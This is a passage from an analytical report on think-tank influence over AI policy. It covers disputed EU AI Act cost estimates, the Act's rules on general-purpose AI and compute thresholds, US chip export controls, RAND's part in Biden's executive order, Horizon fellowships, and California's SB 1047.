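| The same, plus the cost of proving compliance to an outside inspector | about €4.4 billion |

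The last two rows add up yearly figures from the CEPS study, which also used upper estimates of investment. Mueller's headline figure is about seven times the study's own total.

Mueller stood by the €31 billion figure, telling Tech Monitor that the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy, that the 10 percent assumption was arbitrary, and that regulators could lengthen the list later. The 35 percent share doesn't support his figure, because 35 percent of €31 billion is about €11 billion. That share also counts whole sectors as high-risk. In education, for example, the draft covered AI that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not software that draws up timetables.

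He had a better objection to the discount for business as usual. He asked why anyone needed the law if companies already did this work. The Commission answered that it couldn't leave people's safety and rights to companies' good will. That is a fair reply, but it implies that the careless firms the law is aimed at would pay close to the full 17 percent. The 10 percent is also only an assumption. The Commission's own range was 5 to 15 percent, and CEPS accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge it.

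### The €400,000 small business

Mueller also gave a well-known estimate that a small business, with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, could expect to pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product if it needed a quality management system. Such a system is a documented set of procedures for controlling how a company works.

Both sides made mistakes. CEPS said that its study had instead estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality system and get one product approved, and €71,400 a year after that. It suspected Mueller of adding the two highest figures. But Renda and colleagues had added the figures themselves, and their study gives a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450. That range was for a company with 100 employees and no quality system. For a company with 50 employees, the size Mueller was writing about, they estimated €216,000 to €319,000.

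These figures rely heavily on two interviews with one expert on health software at Philips, who described what a medical device company would pay. At a workshop where the team presented the figures, six of the eleven people who responded thought them the most realistic. Most of the experts also thought that €32 an hour, the study's figure for a company's own staff, was too low for people who work on AI. The study also left out the cost of reaching the market later while waiting for approval. CEPS may well have underestimated the cost to some firms, although not by enough to justify €31 billion.

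The Commission used the CEPS study as its main source on costs. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* points out that officials left some of the study's costs out of their own impact assessment, and that the Center for Data Innovation had apparently missed this difference between the two documents. Officials left out the cost of quality management systems, for example, because Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had them and that counting them would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The Commission's use of the study is weak evidence of influence, because the finished study and the draft law appeared in the same month, and nothing shows that a different number would have changed the draft.

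The center's figures were more readily accepted outside government. In February 2022, five months after the CEPS rebuttal, an article from the World Economic Forum (2022) repeated that the Act would add 17 percent to "all AI spending" and cut the profits of a business with €10 million in turnover by 40 percent, which assumes a €400,000 cost and a €1 million profit. ISACA's *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs* later repeated the €400,000 figure and credited it to the EU's impact assessment, although it gave the right company size.

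Money does not easily explain the gap between the two think tanks. Tech Monitor calls ITIF pro-industry, but Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, describes CEPS as funded by all the big technology companies too. Schyns wrote the report for Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that researches and campaigns against corporate lobbying.

### General-purpose AI before ChatGPT

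The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose AI. It classified AI by intended purpose, but a model that can both write poems and screen job applicants has more than one. Council minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that the Commission had thought it unnecessary to define general-purpose AI, because the Act would regulate only high-risk uses. An earlier attempt to control AI for what it might become had also failed. Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor on the Commission's expert group, had proposed "red lines" for artificial general intelligence and for AI that people can no longer understand and control. Others did not take him seriously, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

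The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021. That November, Slovenia, then chairing the Council, added an article on "general purpose AI systems" to the first compromise text. The timing is consistent with the paper having influenced the text but is weak evidence that it did, and other groups were also interested in the issue. ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, argued in early 2022 that leaving these systems out of the Act would put the whole burden of compliance on the companies that used them, many of them small.

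The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) contains proposed articles for the Act, written in legal language. Under these articles, developers would have to meet the draft Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. An outside body would inspect each system before it went on sale.

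The institute is best known for warning that AI could end humanity, but the plan doesn't mention extinction. It is about bias, extremist content, leaked personal data and the trouble small European firms would have complying on behalf of large American companies. Its best example is a language model with an anti-Muslim bias, which could pass the bias on to every product that other companies built with it. The Act already addressed these harms, which probably made the plan easier for officials to accept.

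France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022 and wrote duties for developers into the text. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, compares the successive versions and finds the French one of June 2022 far stricter than those before it. It applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI as a whole, much as the institute wanted, but it let developers assess their own systems, with no outside inspector, and escape the rules by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions.

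The institute also noted that Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, had suggested a version of its proposed definition in a draft opinion. But when colleagues later proposed treating ChatGPT and similar systems as high-risk, which would have brought strict duties, Voss said this would cover many activities that were "not risky at all".

Companies then tried to get the French rules removed. In July 2022 Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves and that some of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which was next to chair the Council, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose systems. The US government sent a paper with similar objections. The Council's final position, in December 2022, kept general-purpose AI in the Act but left the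 Commission to decide the specific duties a year and a half after the law took effect.

### From ChatGPT to foundation models

ChatGPT came out within days of that decision. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators. General-purpose AI had already been in the Council's drafts for a year, so ChatGPT's release doesn't explain why the Act dealt with it, but it does explain why Parliament was unwilling to wait another 18 months for the rules.

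In the spring of 2023, while the European Parliament was still working on its version of the Act, the AI Now Institute and other researchers published a brief with more than 50 signatories. The brief recommended the Council's broad definition of general-purpose AI. It argued that developers must be responsible for their data and design choices, because companies further down the supply chain can't fix every flaw. It also argued that developers should not be able to escape this responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

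Parliament's committees agreed a text in May, and the full Parliament approved its position in June. The text put duties on developers and dropped the exemption for companies that ruled out high-risk uses, as AI Now had wanted. But the strictest duties covered only "foundation models", a narrower category whose name came from a paper by Stanford University researchers. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called these duties perhaps the most significant change from earlier drafts. Developers of these models would have to show they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. Those whose models generate content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

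AI Now can't take sole credit for the two matching points, because Green and Left MEPs had proposed in 2022 that AI with no fixed use count as high-risk, which is stricter than what Parliament adopted. The brief probably strengthened the position of people who already agreed with it.

The Future of Life Institute supported the new duties but objected to the new category of "foundation model". Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, read the category as covering GPT-4, because other firms built on it, but not Claude, because the American company Anthropic sold it only directly. They warned that developers might therefore refuse to supply European start-ups to avoid the heavier rules. They wanted a single set of duties for all general-purpose AI, outside inspection, and checks by developers on who their customers were. By then the institute was also warning that AI could help small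 groups make chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

The final Act dropped the term "foundation model" and went back to "general-purpose AI", as the institute had asked. But it also split these models into two classes with different duties, which the institute had opposed.

### Tiers and a threshold

A think tank was also behind the idea of dividing general-purpose models by capability. In September 2023, The Future Society, a non-profit that had worked on the subject for two years, published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, which proposed three tiers. The paper put more than 400 providers of generative AI in the lowest tier, about 14 providers of general-purpose models in the middle, and about 10 providers of the most advanced models at the top. Six companies appeared in both of the upper tiers. Only the top tier would face every requirement. Regulators would sort models by how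 general their abilities were, using the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in until someone found a better measure.

Over the next ten weeks several others made proposals for the most capable models.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Treatment of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September | The Future Society | The full list of duties, with training compute as a rough guide |
| 13 October | Microsoft | Duties for the most capable only, sorted by compute |
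| 17 October | Council draft, as reported | Outside vetting and audits for "very capable foundation models" |
| Mid-October | Google | No such tier |
| 19 November | France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no binding rules |
| 20 November | Commission compromise | Extra duties above 10^26 calculations |
| December | Final deal | Extra duties above 10^25 calculations |

The Council draft appeared three weeks after The Future Society's plan and resembled it, so the think tank may have helped shape it. But others were promoting similar ideas. Parliament had been discussing tiers since April, and Anderljung and colleagues had suggested training compute as a first test in their July paper on frontier AI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft knew about the Council's plan days before the press did and was asking for a compute test of its own. The Commission's first compute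 threshold, 10^26, matched the one the United States had adopted three weeks earlier.

Google objected to the whole approach in a counter-paper. It compared the top tier to regulating how a factory makes a car instead of crash-testing the car. It also argued that nobody had clear concepts for telling the tiers apart. This second objection had some merit, because compute measures the resources a developer used and only roughly indicates what the model can do. The Future Society's plan more or less acknowledged this by calling for a better measure.

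The threshold is 10^25 calculations over the whole of a model's training (Wang wrongly describes it as calculations per second). The last round of talks lowered it by a factor of ten, which made the law stricter than the Commission's compromise by covering more models. Still, according to the Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the threshold in March 2024, whereas The Future Society had wanted about ten providers in its top tier. All other general-purpose models faced mainly transparency rules, with even lighter treatment for open-source models.

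### Who weakened the rules?

The most quoted evidence of company lobbying is Corporate Europe Observatory's count of meetings. By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI. Of these, 391 were with companies and 174 with trade associations, together 56 percent. Academics, think tanks, research institutes and civil society groups together had 257. Google had the most, with 28, though BEUC, a European consumer group, came second with 18.

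The count covers AI in general, not only the Act, and it is incomplete. Most MEPs did not have to report their meetings, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, never had to. The count also stops before 2023, when negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI between January and the autumn of that year. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12, and academics and research institutes had one.

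Think tanks had far less access than companies, but access doesn't always lead to results. MEPs held 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, the most in any month, and Parliament then adopted its strictest text. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to leave Europe if the company couldn't comply, but he withdrew the threat within days. By October, most of the large American firms had stopped opposing rules for general-purpose AI and were arguing over which models the rules should cover.

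In a thesis, Wang tries to explain why the rules nevertheless became weaker between June and December 2023. Wang traces changes to the text alongside the lobbying and concludes that two small European companies, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, succeeded where large American companies had failed. The two could lobby through their national governments. They could also present themselves as Europe's answer to American dominance, which made their warnings about overregulation easier to believe.

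Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. Mistral was a few months old and had about 20 employees when President Emmanuel Macron invited it to dinner. The founder of Dust, another French start-up at the dinner, wrote that he had said something one week and heard the state announce a policy based on it the next. Mistral's chief lobbyist, Cédric O, had called for more regulation in 2022, when he was France's minister for digital affairs. By 2023 he was warning that the Act would in effect ban European language models.

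In November France, Germany and Italy asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023). Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of a meeting over the three governments' resistance. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government in protest. Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks, and the heads of both Mistral and Aleph Alpha said afterwards that they could accept it.

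This account is plausible and better supported than a count of meetings, but it has weaknesses. It comes from one undergraduate thesis, which relies partly on investigations by Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner groups, so their agreement adds little. The start-ups also used an argument that Google and Microsoft had been making since 2022, that the law should regulate uses, not models. And the French and German governments wanted their own AI industries, so they might have resisted without being asked. France had written the strict text of June 2022, before Mistral existed, and the simplest explanation for why it changed its mind is that it now had a company to protect.

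Some people in Brussels suspect that the big technology companies were still involved. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft and others seemed to lobby less towards the end, while Mistral made their case for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green MEPs asked the Commission whether Mistral had been a front, though the timing of the deal doesn't prove that it was.

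None of these rival accounts explains why the Act covered general-purpose AI at all. The companies wanted it left out, and the Commission had seen no need to include it. After ChatGPT, Parliament would almost certainly have acted on chatbots even without the think tanks. But it could start from a term, a set of draft duties and an argument about small firms that the Future of Life Institute, ALLAI and others had been developing since 2021. Without that work, the EU might have had to begin with nothing in 2023, with a year to finish. This is the strongest case for the think tanks' influence, but it depends on a judgement about how quickly officials could have done the work themselves.

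### The Code of Practice and the talks on delay

The Act left many details to a Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Think tanks and companies both kept trying to influence the Code. The Future Society published five recommendations for improving the third draft. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages from early on". The Code resembles what France, Germany and Italy had asked for in 2023, except that it is backed by a law.

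Technical standards, which spell out what high-risk systems must do, are even harder for outsiders to influence. Private European bodies write them, including CEN-CENELEC, which would not tell Schyns who sat on its AI committee. A participant in standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work takes hours every week and some money, which most non-profits can't spare. A think tank with a few staff can write a good paper on a bill, but would find it harder to sit on a committee for three years.

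The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of it was due to apply two years later, according to an introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. In March 2026 Parliament and the Council were working on a set of changes to the law, known as the AI omnibus, and industry was asking them to postpone the deadlines. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, repeated the old cost figure in its headline. It gave no source for that number, and its text put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, or €16.5 billion over five years, about half the headline figure. It also said that compliance could take 40 percent of a small firm's profits and reduce AI investment by 20 percent. The €31 billion, 40 percent and 20 percent figures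 all match the center's 2021 claims, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Bonefeld-Dahl wrote that a company with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, and cited the CEPS study for the Commission as the source of the lower figure. But in that study, Renda and colleagues had given €319,000 as the most that such a company would pay in its first year.

The article's most useful evidence was an example without an estimate. Animals kept setting off the safety barriers around a manufacturer's machines at night, which stopped production. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but gave up the project after looking at what the Act would require. Bonefeld-Dahl did not name the company, and many people would want strict rules for AI that protects workers from machines. But if industry groups could document enough cases like this one, legislators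 would have a better guide to the cost of the Act than any figure from 2021.

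## How did think tanks shape US policy up to 2024?

Congress passed no law like the EU AI Act in these years, so American think tanks worked mainly through executive branch officials, and in several cases their own staff became those officials. The evidence that they changed policy is fairly strong for the 2022 controls on selling chips to China and weaker for the reporting rules in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is weakest for the fellowships that put technical experts in government offices, although critics have focused heavily on them.

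### CSET's plan for controlling chips

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with Jason Matheny as its first director. Almost all of its money came from Coefficient Giving. Some of its best-known early research was about how companies make advanced chips. Training a large AI model takes thousands of these chips, so a country that can't get them will struggle to build such models.

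A company such as Nvidia designs a chip and pays a factory, called a fab, to make it. The fab needs machines, chemicals and software that only a few firms sell. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon.

Saif Khan of CSET and Carrick Flynn published an early version of the argument for export controls with Brookings in April 2020 (Brookings, 2020). They wrote that democracies could block particular uses and buyers if they kept exclusive control of the best chips. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) turned this into a detailed plan built around "chokepoints", the things China needed to make advanced chips and could buy only from the United States and its allies.

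Under the plan, the United States and its allies would first refuse to sell China the machines and materials for advanced fabs, so that China had to keep importing its best chips. They would then use that dependence as leverage, refusing chips to the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and human rights violators while selling freely to ordinary businesses. Khan thought a broad ban on chips would be a mistake, because private buyers in China were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, and losing those sales could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry.

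### What the October 2022 rule did

The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), issued the rule on 7 October 2022. The rule's stated purpose was to limit China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military decisions and surveillance. It matched Khan's plan much more closely on factories than on chips.

| Subject | CSET's plan, January 2021 | The rule, October 2022 |
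|---|---|---|
| Machines for advanced Chinese fabs | Refuse licences by default | Refuse licences by default |
| Fabs in China that American or allied firms own | Exempt them, with conditions | Judge each application separately |
| Advanced chips | Refuse them to the state and military, allow civilian sales | Require a licence for any sale to China and refuse most |
| Other producing countries | Act together or not at all | Act alone |
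| Chips made abroad with American technology | Control them narrowly, if allies won't cooperate | Control them through new rules on advanced chips and supercomputers |
| Computing power rented over the internet | Vet large customers | No new control |

The most specific match between Khan's proposals and the controls is the treatment of allied-owned factories, but officials could easily have reached it without reading Khan. Foreign companies owned more than 40 percent of China's chip production capacity, so any rule that ignored them would have hurt American allies. Khan had also offered four possible cut-offs for how advanced a factory had to be before the controls applied, so almost any limit the government chose would have resembled one of them.

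The differences are larger. On chips, the bureau did what Khan had advised against. It also acted alone, although CSET had recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines and with South Korea and Taiwan on chips. Khan feared that if the United States acted alone, customers would buy the same products elsewhere and American firms would decline. The bureau did write that it would replace its controls with joint ones if other countries adopted them.

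### From CSET to the White House

Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) described longtermists, who prioritize humanity's distant future, as key players in the decision. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) claimed that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

A report from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, gives a fuller account, drawing on interviews with former officials. Several people from CSET joined the Biden administration at the start. Matheny became the president's deputy assistant for technology and national security, Tarun Chhabra became senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Khan joined the council's staff. Chhabra worked with Chris McGuire, who had been research director of a national commission on AI, to find the chokepoints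 where controls would work and the legal means to impose them. The council's technology staff had an approved strategy paper by the summer of 2021 and a first plan for the controls by the end of that year.

Getting the plan through the government then took most of another year. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy wanted strict limits, while the Treasury led the opposition. Treasury officials thought that China would catch up whatever the United States did, and that Washington would have more leverage if China kept relying on American technology. On the first point, CSET had argued in its research that China lacked the expertise to build the machines it would need. The Treasury's second point was fairly close to Khan's own advice to keep selling ordinary chips.

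Chipmakers such as Nvidia also lobbied hard, in what one council official called a "scorched-earth campaign", but Biden eventually sided with the council. The final push came in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan and China responded with military exercises around the island. An official told the Carnegie researchers that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". The episode illustrates Fagan's point that it helps to have a proposal finished before a crisis.

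Further controls of some kind were likely even without CSET. Washington had been blacklisting Chinese supercomputing centres since 2015, four years before CSET opened. In 2020, under Donald Trump, it barred fabs anywhere in the world from using American equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also wanted limits. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) named him as an architect of the controls, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes him saying in September 2022 that the country needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI.

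CSET's former staff probably made the controls come earlier and concentrate more on AI. ChatGPT can't have prompted that focus, because OpenAI released it almost two months after the rule. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, an interview with McGuire, the interviewer remarks that people inside AI companies believed at the time that more computing power reliably produced better models, but that many outsiders did not. The National Security Council's staff had adopted that belief, so they expected small early restrictions to have large effects later.

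This is the best-documented case of think tank influence on American AI policy, because former officials describe how particular people carried an idea from a research centre into government. It would still be too strong to say that think tanks directed the policy. Once in office, the same people supported a wider ban than Khan had proposed in print, and it took a Taiwan crisis and a decision by the president to bring it into force.

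Think tanks also gave officials a place to explain the policy afterwards. Twenty days after the rule, the head of the export control bureau discussed it at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which published the transcript as *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

### RAND and the executive order

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and took over RAND the following month. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him in the White House, became a senior information scientist there. In April 2023 Alstott wrote a plan for Congress to require licences for advanced AI, to slow its spread. In an email reported by Politico, Alstott said that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had received the plan. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document was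 not yet final.

That September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI and biological weapons, among other dangers. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that what he had heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarises the order, which also covered privacy, discrimination and disruption to jobs. RAND reportedly contributed to Section 4, on safety and security. That section required companies building or planning to build "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could threaten national security, to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

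The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Matheny telling an internal RAND meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action expected the following week. In December 2023, Politico reported that a senior RAND information scientist and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for Section 4. RAND replied that it had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions.

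Both accounts appear in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, wrote the letter. He is hardly neutral, and much of the letter accuses the Biden administration of censorship. But the two accounts differ only over how much RAND contributed, and RAND did not deny that its staff had helped. Nobody has publicly compared a RAND draft with the final text, which would show how much of the wording the White House kept.

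Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the White House was probably well into its drafting by then. If RAND staff were already contributing, the two could match because the same people had worked on both.

The order was also milder than what RAND's people had asked for. Matheny, like Alstott, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, which would let the government stop a company from building a model. The order required companies to disclose what they were doing but not to get permission. An executive order probably could not have created a licensing system without a new law, so the difference may reflect the limits on the president's power more than RAND's standing.

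### Where did the compute threshold come from?

The reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the threshold the EU settled on a few weeks later. Very few models were thought to exceed even the EU's threshold in early 2024, so the American rules, which were written for the next generation of models, probably covered none then on sale.

Think tanks had proposed training compute as a measure before Biden used it. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested it as a first way for regulators to identify frontier models, and in September The Future Society proposed it to the EU as a rough guide. An earlier version, Khan's 2021 plan, dealt with hardware. It called for sellers of AI chips to report who had bought them and how many, and for cloud companies to vet anyone who rented a great deal of AI computing power. The reports on large computing clusters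 in Biden's order follow similar reasoning, that a government can count computers more easily than it can judge what a model can do.

The July paper, some of whose writers worked for AI companies, also called for reporting requirements, so the White House could have heard the same proposals from companies. RAND's staff clearly had access to the people writing the order, and some of their text probably went into it, but a reporting rule of some kind seems likely even without them. They may have had more effect on its details and on how quickly officials produced it. Any effect they had was short-lived, since Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

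### How Horizon's fellowships work

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people with technical knowledge and pays them to work temporarily in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay the salaries of people working in government offices under this arrangement. According to Politico, Coefficient Giving effectively created Horizon in 2022 and paid for its first group of fellows. A spokesman for Coefficient Giving said it played no active part in choosing, training or placing them.

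The host office decides what a fellow does and supervises the work. In October 2023, Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer. The funder's web page listed "drafting legislation" and educating members among fellows' tasks.

Horizon's fellows worked in some influential offices. Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young were working on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional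 offices and six in Democratic offices, and mentioned others at the Commerce Department and the White House.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks this is a conflict of interest, and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Stretton told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where the organisation paying their salary has policy interests, or draft bills or brief legislators on subjects where its backers could gain. Coefficient Giving wanted the government to act on catastrophic risk, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

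Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, that its fellows disagreed about those risks, and that it did not send them to particular congressional offices. Zwetsloot and the funder's spokesman noted that other bodies, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional fellows. Horizon has since told the Washington Examiner that it has many donors and that the host organisation decides all of a fellow's work.

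Stretton's phrase fits the fellow from OpenAI better than the programme as a whole, because a philanthropist, not an AI company, provided most of the money. The reply has a weakness too, since even a programme that does not ask applicants about their beliefs may attract mostly people who already share its founders' concerns. A document the funder last updated in August 2022 listed people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" among possible candidates, though it added that applicants did not need any particular worldview.

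David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the more modest demand that Horizon fully disclose where its fellows come from. This objection holds whatever anyone's motives are, and it is practical because official records are poor. In a July 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz noted that agencies don't have to report these placements to the government's central personnel office. His letter also shows that the practice is not limited to effective altruists, since Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had reportedly used the same law to pay for associates at the White House science office.

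The fellows' effect on policy is much harder to establish. Horizon's own profiles mention one who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and both received offers to stay on. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full-time, though that person had worked mostly on a law to subsidise chip factories. Blumenthal's office would not tell Politico whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. None of this shows that any clause exists because of a fellow. Senators who already worry about AI are also more likely to want a fellow, so agreement between a senator and a fellow is weak evidence of the fellow's influence.

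### The Senate forums and the industry's answer

In September 2023 Schumer began a series of closed-door "AI Insight Forums", at which senators heard from company heads, researchers and campaigners. Photographs of the first forum show at least two Horizon fellows in the room, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. Deborah Raji also attended, so the senators heard her opposing view that talk of extinction would produce the wrong policies.

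New groups were arriving in Washington at about the same time. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described three, most with links to effective altruism. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published research on reducing the risks of frontier AI. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which commissioned polls, said it had met two dozen legislators within a few months of its launch. An entrepreneur was personally funding the third, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

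Access did not lead to strict federal rules, which suggests that it does not reliably produce influence. In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, three of whom had hosted Horizon fellows, published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in spending on AI research and development and left most of the work on safety rules to committees.

By then IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign, with support from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Its message was that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and that strict safety rules would give away America's lead over China.

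Some legislators changed their tone. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out. A year later, as co-chair of a House task force on AI, he told Politico that fear was not enough for a law and that he first wanted to hear which specific danger a law was meant to prevent. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies and called licences for frontier models "the wrong path". Young, one of the senators with a Horizon fellow, thought the government had already taken broadly the right steps.

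Lieu's question was reasonable, and in 2024 the groups that warned of catastrophe had only a partial answer. Anderljung and colleagues had conceded in 2023 that the models then on release did not seem to have such dangerous capabilities. Even without any lobbying, Lieu might have become more sceptical as he learned more.

The argument about a race with China had helped people who wanted chip controls. It now helped opponents of safety rules too, and CSET's researchers could not control who used it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies used rivalry with China to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of New America, another think tank, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

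### California's SB 1047

The most direct attempt to write catastrophic AI risk into American law was SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its co-sponsors, which in California means an outside group that helps develop a bill and campaigns for it.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Biden's order had set the same computing threshold for reporting, but the bill would also have required developers to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

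OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and so did Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Many of them said it would drive developers out of California or discourage companies from publishing their models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, received some of them, and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the amended bill in August.

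Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Google made a similar argument in Brussels, saying that a model's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. This is a serious objection to any compute threshold, although a rule that also covered small models would have applied to many more of the companies that were already complaining.

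Lobbying may have influenced Newsom, who governs the state where most of these companies are based, but it is unclear from his veto message how much. The bill's supporters had persuaded the legislature to pass it before he vetoed it. A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, which became California's law on publishing risk plans.

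## How has their influence in Washington changed since 2025?

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the former CSET staff who had worked for Joe Biden left with him, and free-market and conservative institutes gained access to the White House. A researcher from their circle became the main staff writer of the government's AI plan. The institutes' influence is harder to show than their access, because AI companies asked the government directly for many of the same things. Several of the institutes also wanted a ban on state AI laws, which Congress rejected twice. In 2026 the government began to worry about catastrophic risk again, mainly because of what new models could do to computer networks.

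### Who gained access

Dean Ball began writing about AI as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. On 3 April 2025 the R Street Institute, a centre-right Washington think tank, published *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, which Ball wrote with Greg Lukianoff and R Street's Adam Thierer. About two weeks later Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The National Cryptologic Foundation's biography *Dean Woodley Ball* describes him as the "primary staff drafter" of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July. On 11 August he announced that he was leaving to rejoin the Foundation for American Innovation, according to MeriTalk.

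The Foundation for American Innovation had already welcomed the plan. Its post *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) called the plan "a giant leap in the right direction". The foundation was praising the work of a former colleague who would soon return, so its approval is poor evidence that outsiders had won an argument inside the White House.

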